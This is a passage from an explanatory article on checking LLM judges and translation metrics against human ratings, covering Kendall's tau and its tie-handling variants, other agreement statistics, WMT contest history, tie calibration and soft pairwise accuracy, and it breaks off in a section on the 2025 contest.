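# Validating LLM judges by correlation with human ratings: Kendall's tau and its limits

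## How an LLM judge is checked against human ratings

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to score, compare or classify the output of other systems. A developer comparing two summarisation programs, for example, could pay people to read several hundred summaries from each, but it is far cheaper to give a language model the summaries and a description of a good one, and ask it to mark each from 1 to 5. Those marks are useful only if they resemble the marks people would give, so researchers compare the two on a sample. They call this meta-evaluation and usually reduce the result to an agreement statistic. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, list the common ones: accuracy, precision, recall, Cohen's kappa, and the correlation coefficients of Pearson, Spearman and Kendall.

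*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, covers 13 studies that correlated a judge's scores with those of experts. The correlations range from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. These figures mix two measures, since ten of the studies used Pearson's coefficient and three used Spearman's. Kendall's tau would usually be lower than either on the same ratings.

### From outputs to one figure

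To validate a judge, researchers first pick N systems and M inputs, such as news articles, and have every system produce one output for each input. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which examines the procedure on six public datasets, reports that there are usually a few to a few dozen systems and tens to thousands of inputs. SummEval, a widely used collection of news summaries, has 16 systems and 100 articles, for a total of 1,600 summaries.

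People then rate the outputs. For SummEval, three annotators rated every summary from 1 to 5 on each of four qualities, including coherence, and the average of the three ratings serves as the human score. Next, the judge scores the same outputs. Gao and colleagues gave their judges the source text, the output and a definition of the quality, and asked for a brief analysis followed by a rating on a new line. They took a single rating in some runs and averaged ten sampled ratings in others. A small program extracts the number from the judge's reply, but this can fail. *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, leaves out every item whose reply the parser cannot read, so its figures cover only the readable replies. Finally, the researchers compute the agreement between the human and judge scores.

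The procedure is much the same when the ratings are labels. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models comply with requests that violate research integrity norms. To check its two judges, the researchers drew 1,000 model responses, 200 for each of five ways of framing the request. Three people labelled every response using the same rubric as the judges, and the researchers compared each judge's labels with the human consensus. Any two annotators agreed on 90.5% to 93.2% of the responses. A judge's agreement with humans means little unless it is compared with how often humans agree with one another. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, treats the reliability of the human graders as the ceiling for any judge.

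### Kendall's tau

The British statistician Maurice Kendall published tau in 1938. It uses nothing but the order of the scores. Take every possible pair of outputs and ask whether the judge and the humans put the two in the same order. If they do, the pair is concordant; if they put them in opposite orders, it is discordant. Among n outputs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. When no two scores are equal, and C and D stand for the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs,

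tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Tau is 1 when every pair is concordant and −1 when the judge completely reverses the human order. It averages 0 when the judge's scores are unrelated to the human ones.

Here are five summaries with human scores and the scores of three invented judges.

| Summary | Humans (0–100) | Noisy judge (1–10) | Curved judge (1–10) | Coarse judge (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 8 | 10 | 3 |
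| B | 80 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 50 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 20 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Five summaries make ten pairs. The noisy judge ranks B above A and E above D, the reverse of the human ranking, so those two pairs are discordant. The other eight are concordant, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

When there are no ties, tau converts directly into the share of pairs that the judge orders as people do, while Pearson's coefficient has no similarly simple interpretation. Every pair is either concordant or discordant, so if the concordant share is p, tau is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which gives p = (1 + tau)/2. A tau of 0.6 means that the judge orders 80% of pairs as people do, a tau of 0.3 means 65%, and a tau of 0 means 50%, the share expected by chance.

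### Ties

A judge that scores from 1 to 5 will give many outputs the same score, and a pair with equal scores is neither concordant nor discordant. The coarse judge in the table ties A with B and D with E, which leaves eight concordant pairs, no discordant pairs and two ties.

Kendall's formula of 1938, now known as tau-a, keeps the tied pairs in the denominator. In the notation of Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, slightly adapted, Th counts the pairs tied only in the human scores, Tj those tied only in the judge's scores, and Thj those tied in both:

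tau-a = (C − D) / (C + D + Th + Tj + Thj)

For the coarse judge, this gives 8/10 = 0.8. Tied pairs count in the denominator but not in the numerator, so they limit how far tau-a can get from zero, even when the humans and the judge agree on the ties. If people had also rated A equal to B and D equal to E, the coarse judge would match them on every pair, but tau-a would still be 0.8.

In 1945 Kendall published a correction, tau-b:

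tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + Th)(C + D + Tj))

With perfect agreement and shared ties, tau-b is 8/√(8 × 8) = 1. With the human scores in the table, which contain no ties, it is 8/√(8 × 10) = 0.89. The formula leaves out pairs that both the judge and the humans tie, so the judge gets no direct credit for recognising that two outputs are equally good. If the judge or the humans give every output the same score, the denominator is zero and tau-b is undefined.

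Most people who compute Kendall's tau with software get tau-b. SciPy, a Python library, returns tau-b by default and does not offer tau-a separately, because the two are equal when there are no ties. The five-item example in its documentation has two concordant pairs, six discordant pairs, one pair tied in one list and one pair tied in both. Tau-b is −4/√(9 × 8) = −0.47, while tau-a would be −0.40. When a paper reports only "Kendall's tau", readers can't tell from the name which version is meant. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), for instance, lists tau as a measure that handles ties but defines it with the 1938 formula for untied data.

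Ties also stop (1 + tau)/2 from giving the share of pairs that a judge puts in the human order. The noisy judge and the coarse judge both put eight of the ten pairs in the human order, yet their tau-b values are 0.60 and 0.89. For the coarse judge, the formula gives 95%, while the true share is 80%. The coarse judge scores higher because it tied the two pairs that the noisy judge got wrong. Whether a judge should score higher for this is disputed, and organisers of translation evaluations have used several rules for ties besides these two.

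### Pearson and Spearman

Pearson's coefficient r measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when one plots the judge's scores j against the human scores h. With bars for averages,

r = Σ(h − h̄)(j − j̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(j − j̄)²)

Spearman's rho is Pearson's coefficient computed on ranks instead of scores, with the best output ranked 1, the next 2, and so on. A shorter formula is also used, rho = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an output's two ranks. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, notes that the two are equivalent only when there are no ties. The noisy judge misplaces four summaries by one rank each, so Σd² is 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

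| | Noisy judge | Curved judge | Coarse judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Spearman | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| tau-a | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| tau-b | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The curved judge gets the order exactly right but distorts the distances between scores. It gives A full marks and puts B, which people liked almost as much, at the bottom of the scale with the rest. The noisy judge gets the distances nearly right but swaps two pairs of close neighbours. The noisy judge therefore has a much higher Pearson correlation, while the curved judge has a much higher tau. Deutsch and colleagues plot the same contrast with made-up data and describe Spearman as a compromise, close to Pearson on the noisy judge and to Kendall on the curved one. They advise measuring both Pearson and Kendall when straight-line agreement and correct ordering both matter.

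Pearson's r and Kendall's tau also differ in size for the same judge. If human and judge scores follow a joint normal distribution, tau equals (2/π) arcsin r. A Pearson correlation of 0.69, the median in the healthcare review, then corresponds to a tau of about 0.48, which means the judge puts roughly 74% of pairs in the same order as the human ratings. Real ratings on short scales are not normally distributed, so this conversion is only a guide, but a judge with a Pearson correlation of 0.69 in one paper and a judge with a tau of 0.48 in another may be equally good.

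Researchers like tau partly because the units of the scale do not affect it. People can score out of 100 and the judge out of 10 without anyone having to decide how one scale maps onto the other. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores, even a nonlinear one, leaves both tau and Spearman's correlation unchanged, while Pearson's correlation is unaffected only by a change of unit or zero point.

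Extreme scores also affect tau less than they affect Pearson. When Deutsch and colleagues added one outlier to their noisy judge, at 100 on both scales, Pearson came out at 0.99 and Kendall at 0.82. An outlier can also lower Pearson. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a system that assembles psychiatric patients' histories from their health records, used a judge to count errors in each summary. In one summary the judge reported 100 errors, of which a human annotator upheld five. That single summary accounts for the gap between a Pearson correlation of 0.51 and a Spearman correlation of 0.77. An outlier's effect on tau is limited because each output appears in only n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, a share of 2/n. One extreme score can therefore disturb at most 2% of the pairs in a set of 100 outputs, but up to 40% in a set of five.

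Kendall's tau compares only rankings, so it can be high even when a judge's scores are wrong. The judge in *CliniCIRCA* ranked the summaries by number of errors much as the annotator did, but it overreported by an average of 4.3 errors per summary. Lin's concordance coefficient, which requires the actual values to match, was only 0.10. The paper concludes that the judge is fit for triage and ranking, but that its counts should not be published as error rates. Pearson's correlation would not have revealed a constant error of this kind either. As *BenGER* notes, a grader that is too strict by the same amount every time can correlate highly with human grades even though all its grades are wrong. *BenGER* therefore also reports the average distance between judge and human grades, and their agreement on who passes.

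### Kappa and alpha

For categories such as pass and fail, researchers mostly use agreement coefficients that correct for chance. Raw agreement can be very misleading when one category is rare. Artstein gives the example of a text of about 19,000 words, of which about 200 mark the renaming of a gene. If two annotators each picked out 200 words, with none in common, they would still agree on about 98% of the text.

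Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement p with the agreement e that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e)

scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.cohen_kappa_score*, a standard Python implementation, estimates e from how often each rater uses each label. For the two annotators with no finds in common, e is about 97.9%, which is a hair above p, and kappa is about −0.01.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) explains that it can be used with any number of raters, with categories, ranks or measurements, and with missing values. In the paper's simplest example, two observers give yes/no answers on ten items and agree on six. Alpha is 0.095, and kappa for the same answers is 0.091, so their 60% agreement is hardly better than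 chance.

Different kinds of rating call for different coefficients. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), which tests how models clarify vague requests in computational science, validated its judges on 80 cases. It used kappa for yes/no outcomes, weighted kappa for ordered categories (it penalises large disagreements more than small ones) and Spearman for continuous scores. On yes/no ratings, several of these coefficients can have the same value, so the choice matters less.

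Judge studies often use alpha for another purpose, to measure whether several judges agree with each other. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) computes alpha over five judges and, for summaries, tau between the judges' scores and the average of the experts' scores. Clarifying the rubric's wording raised agreement among the judges but not their agreement with people, so a high alpha among judges is no substitute for human ratings.

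### Whole systems, single outputs and grouping

After choosing a coefficient, researchers must decide which scores to compare. For system-level agreement, they average each of the N systems' scores over all M inputs, then compare the judge's averages with the human ones. This shows whether the judge ranks the systems as people do. For item-level agreement, which translation researchers call segment-level, they compare the scores of individual outputs. They can compute one coefficient over all N × M outputs, or they can group the outputs by input or by system, compute a coefficient within each group, and average the results.

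In the following invented example three systems each summarise three texts. The human score stands before the stroke, the judge's score after it.

| System | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 / 7 | 7 / 9 | 5 / 8 | 7 / 8 |
| Q | 8 / 4 | 4 / 3 | 3 / 5 | 5 / 4 |
| R | 6 / 6 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 3 / 3 |

| What is compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| The three system averages | 1.00 |
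| Outputs for the same text: average of 0.33, 1 and 1 | 0.78 |
| All nine outputs: 27 concordant pairs, 9 discordant | 0.50 |
| Outputs from the same system: average of −0.33, −0.33 and 0.33 | −0.11 |

The rows differ only in their grouping. This judge ranks the systems perfectly and is decent at picking the best summary of a given text, but it is useless for finding the texts on which a given system did badly.

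A judge's correlation with human ratings can depend on how the scores are grouped. One GPT-4 judge that Gao and colleagues tested, scoring from 1 to 5, had an average correlation with people of 0.92 across systems but 0.31 within systems. They also ranked 32 automatic evaluators on SummEval under all twelve combinations of four groupings and three correlation coefficients. No two combinations gave the same ranking, and changing the grouping affected the rankings more than changing the coefficient.

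Their results also contain an argument against tau. They randomly split each dataset in half, ranked the evaluators on each half and measured how similar the two rankings were. With all outputs in one pool, the choice of coefficient hardly mattered, as similarity was 0.77 with Pearson and 0.75 with tau. On system averages, it was 0.70 with Pearson and only 0.49 with tau. The datasets have between 5 and 16 systems, and tau ignores the distances between scores, so it has little information to use with so few points.

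The names of the groupings are easy to confuse. Gao and colleagues use "item level" for comparison within one system, whereas Deutsch and colleagues use "group-by-item" for comparison within one source text.

Researchers usually compare answers to the same input when people will use the judge to pick the best of several answers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) computes tau-b within each query and averages over queries, although its main measure is accuracy. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, the 2026 contest for automatic evaluators at the main spoken-language translation conference, still uses tau-b to score entrants on single translations, grouped by source. For whole systems, it uses soft pairwise accuracy, which compares the confidence that one system beats another based on the evaluator's scores with the confidence based on human ratings.

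Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied both measures to the contest's development data in *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*. They compared a general language model, prompted to judge from written transcripts, with COMETKiwi, a model trained to estimate translation quality. On translations into Chinese, the LLM judge scored higher on single outputs (a tau-b of 0.475 against 0.364) but much lower on systems (a soft pairwise accuracy of 33% against 89%). On translations into German, it scored higher on both. The data cover four translation systems, so each system-level figure is based on six pairs of systems.

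## Translation metrics, 2010 to 2023: how the rule for ties decides the winner

Machine translation has the longest record of checking automatic evaluators against human judgement. WMT, the field's main research conference, has run a yearly contest for these evaluators since 2008. Translation researchers call an automatic evaluator a metric, whether it counts the words a translation shares with a human translation, as the old standard BLEU does, or asks a language model for a score. Contestants receive the output of many translation systems and return a score for every segment, usually a sentence. The organisers compare these scores with human judgements and rank the metrics. For years they used Kendall's tau to make this comparison for single segments, but they kept changing how it handled ties, and some metrics ranked much higher or lower depending on the rule.

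### The formulas of 2010, 2013 and 2014

In the early contests, annotators saw five systems' translations of the same sentence and ranked them from best to worst, with ties allowed. Each ranking gives ten pairs of translations, and the organisers checked whether the metric agreed with the annotator on each pair.

The 2010 contest dropped every pair that the annotator had tied. Annotators had only five ranks to give, while a metric could return any number, so the organisers thought it unfair to penalise a metric for a slight difference between two translations of equal rank. They were stricter about ties in the metric's own scores. If the annotator preferred one translation and the metric scored both the same, the pair counted as discordant. With Tj again standing for the pairs that only the automatic evaluator ties,

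tau-2010 = (C − D − Tj) / (C + D + Tj)

New organisers took over in 2013 and found this too harsh. In the view of Macháček and Bojar (2013), in *Results of the WMT13 Metrics Shared Task*, a metric that sees no difference between two translations should lose less than one that reverses the human preference. They dropped the metric's ties too:

tau-2013 = (C − D) / (C + D)

This lasted one year. Macháček and Bojar (2014), in *Results of the WMT14 Metrics Shared Task*, conceded that it "was not a good idea", because a metric could tie all the difficult pairs and be marked only on the easy ones. Their new formula put the metric's ties back into the denominator, so that a tie earns nothing and costs less than a wrong order:

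tau-2014 = (C − D) / (C + D + Tj)

The noisy judge from the previous section reversed two pairs of summaries that the coarse judge tied. The formula for tau determines how much that difference affects their scores.

| Formula | Used by WMT | Noisy judge | Coarse judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-2010 | 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| tau-2013 | 2013 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| tau-2014 | 2014–2016 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
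| tau-b | from 2021 or 2022 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

A metric that never produces ties gets the same value from the first three formulas, so the choice between them affects only metrics that do. DiscoTK-Light-Kool, a 2014 entry, was designed to give every system the same score on most segments. On translations into English, it averaged −0.996 by the 2010 formula, 0.676 by the 2013 formula and 0.002 by the 2014 formula. The best ordinary metric that year got 0.386 by all three, so DiscoTK-Light-Kool would have won easily under the 2013 formula.

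The difference between −0.996 and 0.002 implies that DiscoTK-Light-Kool tied about 99.8% of the pairs that people had put in order. The 0.676 was therefore calculated from a few dozen pairs per language, out of more than 20,000, and its margin of error was ±0.256.

Macháček and Bojar also considered giving metrics credit for ties that people share, which none of the three formulas does. Their candidate formula added the shared ties Thj to the numerator and counted every pair in the denominator:

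(C + Thj − D) / (C + D + Th + Tj + Thj)

They rejected it because it could be gamed as well. In a hard case a tie is the safest answer, since it never lowers the score and may well match a human tie. A metric that gave every translation the same score would get a result equal to the share of human ties, which would have put it among the best on the 2013 data. It would have done less well on the 2014 data. DiscoTK-Light-Kool got 0.211 by this formula, which means annotators had tied roughly 21% of pairs, while the best metric got 0.318.

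### Why ties became so common

From 2017 to 2020, annotators scored each translation out of 100, but there were too few ratings per sentence to trust small differences. The organisers therefore kept only pairs whose scores were more than 25 points apart and treated each as a preference for the higher-scored translation. This left no human ties, and the organisers went back to the 2010 formula for ties in the metric's scores.

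Ties returned with a more careful method of human rating, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional translators mark every error in a translation and rate its severity. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) gives the weights used in Google's version. A major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1 point, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a passage too garbled to analyse 25. A segment's score is the sum of these points.

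Sums like these take few values, and every flawless translation gets exactly zero. As translation systems improved, more of their output was flawless. In the 2024 ratings, for instance, GPT-4's translations from English into Spanish averaged 0.12 points per segment. At most 12% of those segments can have contained anything worse than a minor punctuation error, since any such error adds at least one point. Deutsch and colleagues found that human ties made up as many as 53% of the English–German pairs in the data they studied. The 2010, 2013 and 2014 formulas all leave out human ties, so they ignore more than half of the pairs in such a dataset.

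Some of these ties are weaker evidence of equal quality than others. Two translations without errors are equally good as far as the rater can tell, but a translation with one major error also gets the same score as one with five minor errors, and few readers would call those two equivalent.

Tau-b, which keeps human ties in its denominator, came into use with MQM. Deutsch and colleagues date the switch to 2021, but Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, date it to 2022 and say that the 2021 contest still used the older formula.

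### GEMBA, an LLM judge that mostly answers 95

Kocmi and Federmann's metric, GEMBA, was one of the first LLM judges for translation. Its main prompt gives a GPT model the source sentence, a translation and, in one version, a human reference translation. The model scores one segment at a time, from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect meaning and grammar). If a reply contains no valid score, the program reruns the prompt with more randomness until it gets one.

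GEMBA was tested on the 2022 contest data, which contain about 106,000 segments from 54 translation systems and human translators, in three language pairs. The measure for whole systems was pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric ranks in the same order as the human ratings do. The measure for segments was tau-b. GPT-4 was new at the time and the scores are now only of historical interest, but the pattern in them matters for what followed.

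| Metric | Systems: pairwise accuracy | Segments: English–German | English–Russian | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA (GPT-4), with reference | 89.8% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| GEMBA (GPT-4), no reference | 87.6% | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| MetricX XXL | 85.0% | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| COMET-22 | 83.9% | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| BLEU | 70.8% | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

GEMBA ranked systems more accurately than every metric in the 2022 contest, including the winner, MetricX XXL, but on single segments it only matched the best trained metrics or fell somewhat behind them. Kocmi and Federmann suspected that ties caused this. GPT-4's scores were almost all multiples of five, although the prompt asks for a continuous scale. With a reference, 53.3% of all scores were 95, 21.3% were 90 and 8.6% were 100. Without one, 60.6% were 95. Two scores drawn independently from the first distribution would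 tie about 34% of the time, and two from the second about 41%. No two systems tied, because their scores are averages over many segments.

Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence in the table is mixed. The version without a reference has more scores of 95, yet it got a higher tau-b on two of the three language pairs. Tau-b does lower a judge's score for tying pairs that people did not tie, but much less than the 2010 formula does, and the coarse judge's results show that tying a pair can score better than guessing its order.

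Deutsch and colleagues then evaluated the same judge, GEMBA with GPT-4, by several formulas, using the same GPT-4 scores and human ratings each time. It ranked 1st of 18 metrics by tau-b, 15th by the 2010 formula, which treats every unshared tie as an error, and 6th by the statistic they propose, a calibrated accuracy described below.

### Two metrics that tau-b cannot tell apart

A small example from their paper shows what tau-b misses. People and two metrics score the same six translations, and the people give four of them the same score.

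| Translation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| First metric | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Second metric | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Six translations make 15 pairs, and the first metric gets 14 of them right. It gives equal scores to the first four translations, which people also rate as equal (six pairs), and correctly scores each of them below the fifth and sixth (eight pairs). Its one error is to put the fifth and sixth in the wrong order. The second metric correctly orders all nine pairs in which people see a difference, but it also gives unequal scores in the six pairs where people see none.

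| | First metric | Second metric |
|---|---|---|
| Concordant (C) | 8 | 9 |
| Discordant (D) | 1 | 0 |
| Tied by humans only (Th) | 0 | 6 |
| Tied by both (Thj) | 6 | 0 |
| tau-2010, tau-2013 and tau-2014 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| tau-a | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| tau-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Share of all 15 pairs judged as people do | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The first metric gets one pair wrong and the second gets six wrong, but the three older WMT formulas give the second a perfect score because they leave out those six pairs. The second metric also scores higher under tau-a. Tau-b includes the six pairs, but its scores for the two metrics differ by less than 0.01, with 7/√(9 × 9) for the first and 9/√(15 × 9) for the second.

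Whether these count as six mistakes depends on what the metric is for. Preferring one flawless translation to another does no harm if the user only wants the best of several translations, but differences that no reader can see would mislead someone who wants to know whether a new system has improved on the old one.

### Segments that drop out of the average

Tau-b has a second weakness when researchers group translations by source segment. It is undefined for any segment whose translations all get the same score, so researchers usually leave those segments out and average the rest.

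Tau-b is undefined on segments where people gave every translation the same score, so these drop out of the average for all metrics. A segment also drops out for any metric that scores all its translations equally, which means that two metrics' averages can cover different segments. Deutsch and colleagues compare Metric-X, which returns finely graded scores, with MaTESe, which marks errors in a translation and adds them up, and so often returns equal scores. Tau-b was defined on 1,133 segments for Metric-X but only 773 for MaTESe. MaTESe had the higher published average only because the segments it could not rank, which tend to be hard, were left out. Metric-X was better on the segments where both had a defined value.

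A developer can exploit this by dividing a metric's scores into a few wide buckets and treating all scores in a bucket as equal. For the invented systems P, Q and R from the previous section, the judge's tau was 0.33 on the first text and 1 on each of the other two, an average of 0.78. Suppose the judge now reports only "low" for scores of 1 to 3, "middle" for 4 to 7 and "high" for 8 to 10. All three summaries of the first text become "middle", so tau-b is undefined there and the judge's worst text drops out of the average. On the second text, Q and R are now both "low" and tau-b falls to 0.82. On the third it stays at 1. The average over the two remaining texts is 0.91.

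The judge's correlation rose by 0.13 even though its scores now carry less information. Deutsch and colleagues also grouped Metric-X's scores into buckets of equal width and found that this could raise its correlation considerably while reducing the number of segments used to calculate it.

Setting undefined values to zero would stop this, but it would treat a metric that correctly scores translations as similar like one that scores them at random. Deutsch and colleagues chose instead to stop using tau.

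### Tie-aware accuracy and calibration

They propose to count how many pairs the metric judges as people do, with a shared tie as one of the ways to be right:

accuracy = (C + Thj) / (C + D + Th + Tj + Thj)

This accuracy is the last row of the six-translation example. Its denominator is the number of pairs, so it is never zero and no segment drops out. In the bucket example, the accuracy falls from 0.89 to 0.56 when the judge switches to three grades, because the first text now counts as three wrong answers. Doubling the accuracy and subtracting one gives a score from −1 to 1, the same scale as tau.

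The formula closely resembles the one that Macháček and Bojar rejected in 2014, except that it no longer penalizes a reversed pair more than a missed tie. On its own, it would give most metrics unfairly low scores, because a trained metric such as COMET returns numbers with many decimal places and almost never gives two different translations the same score. Where people tie 53.4% of pairs, a metric that never ties would get at most 46.6%, even if it ordered every other pair correctly.

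Deutsch and colleagues therefore convert small differences in score into ties before they compute the accuracy. Two translations count as tied if the metric's scores for them differ by no more than a threshold, and a procedure called tie calibration finds the threshold that suits each metric best:

1. List all pairs of translations to be compared, each with the human verdict and the size of the difference between the metric's two scores.
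2. Sort the list by that difference, smallest first.
3. Set the threshold to zero, so that only exact ties count, and compute the accuracy.
4. Raise the threshold to the next difference on the list and turn the pairs with that difference into ties. A pair that people had tied is now right. A pair that the metric had ordered correctly is now wrong. A pair that it had ordered wrongly stays wrong.
5. Go on to the end of the list and keep the threshold with the highest accuracy.

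Because the list is sorted, the program can go through it just once, updating its counts as it goes. When translations are grouped by source, each metric still gets a single threshold for all segments.

For the second metric in the six-translation example, the procedure runs as follows.

| Threshold | Pairs judged as people do | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 15 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 10 of 15 | 0.67 |
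| 2 | 10 of 15 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 9 of 15 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 7 of 15 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 6 of 15 | 0.40 |

With a threshold of 1, the metric gets three of the six human ties right but wrongly ties two pairs it had ordered correctly. Calibration helps only a little here, because the metric spaces translations that humans rated equal as far apart as those they rated unequal. If it had scored the six translations 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 1 and 2, a threshold of 0.03 would have got all 15 pairs right. The first metric does best with a threshold of zero, so it stays at 0.93.

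Ties made in this way can be inconsistent. At a threshold of 1, the second metric ties the first translation with the second and the second with the third, but ranks the third above the first. This does not matter for counting pairs, but it means the calibrated verdicts cannot always be converted back into a list of scores.

### How well the new statistic holds up

The 2014 objection also applies to tie-aware accuracy, because a metric that always predicts a tie scores 0.534 on data where people tie 53.4% of pairs. Deutsch and colleagues reply that metrics now have to predict ties correctly. When professionals rate both translations the same in half of all comparisons, a metric that recognises these ties deserves credit, and the older formulas give it none.

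Calibration also removes much of the incentive to cheat. With a large enough threshold, every metric predicts only ties and scores 0.534. Since the procedure keeps the best threshold it finds, no calibrated metric can score below that. A metric that ties everything therefore cannot outscore any other calibrated metric, whereas DiscoTK-Light-Kool could have won under the 2013 formula.

Calibrated accuracy is still hard to interpret. On these data the scale effectively starts at 0.534, so an accuracy of 0.60 is a modest achievement. The same 0.60 would mean something else on a dataset with few ties. Readers also cannot tell from the accuracy whether it comes from spotting ties or from ordering pairs. To separate the two, Deutsch and colleagues suggest computing precision and recall for ties and for ordered pairs separately.

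A more serious complaint is that calibration sets the threshold, which is how large a score difference must be to count, using the same ratings that then test the metric. Deutsch and colleagues answer that the purpose is to compare metrics that produce ties with metrics that do not, and that all of them get the same help. This seems reasonable for ranking metrics. Calibration sets only one number per metric, on thousands of pairs, which leaves little room for fitting noise.

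Deutsch and colleagues also applied thresholds fitted on one dataset to another, and the thresholds transferred poorly. They suspect that this happens when the two datasets contain very different shares of ties. A developer with new translations and no human ratings cannot know the right threshold, and so should expect the metric to agree with people less often than the calibrated figure suggests.

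Calibration may not help all metrics equally, either. If a metric has finely graded scores, its tie threshold can be set anywhere. GEMBA's scores are nearly all multiples of five, so a threshold below 5 changes almost nothing, while a threshold of 5 ties its most common score, 95, with both 90 and 100. Calibration can therefore hardly adjust GEMBA, which is left with the ties it already produces. This may partly explain why GEMBA ranks 1st by tau-b but 6th by calibrated accuracy, though its tau-b probably also benefited from segments that dropped out.

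WMT adopted calibrated accuracy for single segments in 2023. In 2024, Freitag and colleagues, including Deutsch, kept it, removed Pearson's correlation from the contest, and introduced soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems.

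## Translation judges, 2024 to 2026: good at ranking systems, weaker on single translations

GEMBA ranked systems better than the trained metrics of its day but was no better on single segments. The gap between the two tasks had widened by the 2025 contest, where GPT-4.1 ranked whole systems better than any other evaluator but did worse on single segments than a program that counts matching character sequences. In 2026 the best LLM judges led on both tasks. The organisers had meanwhile changed the segment-level statistic, the human ratings and the reference translations, so better models may explain only part of the improvement.

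### Soft pairwise accuracy

From 2021 to 2023 the contest scored metrics on whole systems by pairwise accuracy. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, object that this statistic ignores how certain a preference is. If the human ratings put one system ahead by a margin that could easily be chance, a metric that scores the other system higher still gets no credit for the pair. Researchers who compare two systems normally check whether the difference is statistically significant, so a good metric should match people's confidence as well as their preference.

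Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) therefore compares two p-values for each pair of systems, one from the human ratings (ph) and one from the judge's scores (pj):

SPA = average over all pairs of systems of 1 − |ph − pj|

Each p-value comes from a permutation test. If two systems were equally good, it would not matter which one had produced which translation of a sentence. The test swaps the two systems' scores on a random selection of sentences and recalculates the difference between their averages. It does this 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference is at least as large as the real one. A value of 0.01 means that the first system is almost certainly better, 0.99 means that the second almost certainly is, and 0.5 means that the scores do not show which is better.

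The invented systems Q and R from the first section have only three texts each, few enough to go through every possible swap.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score of Q minus that of R | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Judge's score of Q minus that of R | −2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Swapping the scores on a text changes the sign of its difference, so each row has eight possible totals. For the human ratings, only the original arrangement reaches 6, so ph is 1/8 = 0.125. For the judge, the totals are 7, 3, 3, 1, −1, −3, −3 and −7. Three of the eight are at least 3, so pj is 3/8 = 0.375. The pair's score is 1 − |0.125 − 0.375| = 0.75.

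Pairwise accuracy would give this pair a full point, because the judge also prefers Q. If the judge had preferred R by the same margin, pj would be 0.875 and the pair would score 0.25, compared with 0 under pairwise accuracy. The other two pairs, P with Q and P with R, each score 1 because both p-values are 0.125. The judge's SPA is therefore 2.75/3 = 0.92, while its system-level tau is 1.00.

Pairwise accuracy also takes few distinct values. In the 2022 contest's English–German data, 14 systems made 91 pairs, and the 21 metrics that Thompson and colleagues compared received only 11 different scores, with five metrics tied on one value. SPA gave all 21 a different score. With SPA, the difference between two metrics was significant in 163 of the 210 comparisons, against 108 with pairwise accuracy. When the researchers removed some of the translation systems, the ranking of metrics by SPA changed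 less than the ranking by pairwise accuracy.

SPA is harder to interpret, however. An SPA of 0.85 does not mean that the judge puts 85% of pairs in the human order, although the two numbers are often close. A judge that cannot tell systems apart gets about 0.5, so only scores above that are useful. The LLM judge that scored 33% on speech translations into Chinese therefore did worse than such a judge would, though on only four systems. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) measures how much human annotation a metric could save instead of measuring agreement.

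### GPT-4.1 and chrF in 2025

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) describes a contest with 16 language pairs, up from three the year before, and about 20 translation systems for each. For 14 of the pairs, annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA), marking the errors in a translation and then scoring it on a slider from 0% ("broken") to 100% ("perfect"). The other two, Japanese–Chinese and English–Korean, kept MQM. To save effort, annotators rated only the half of the source texts whose translations differed most.

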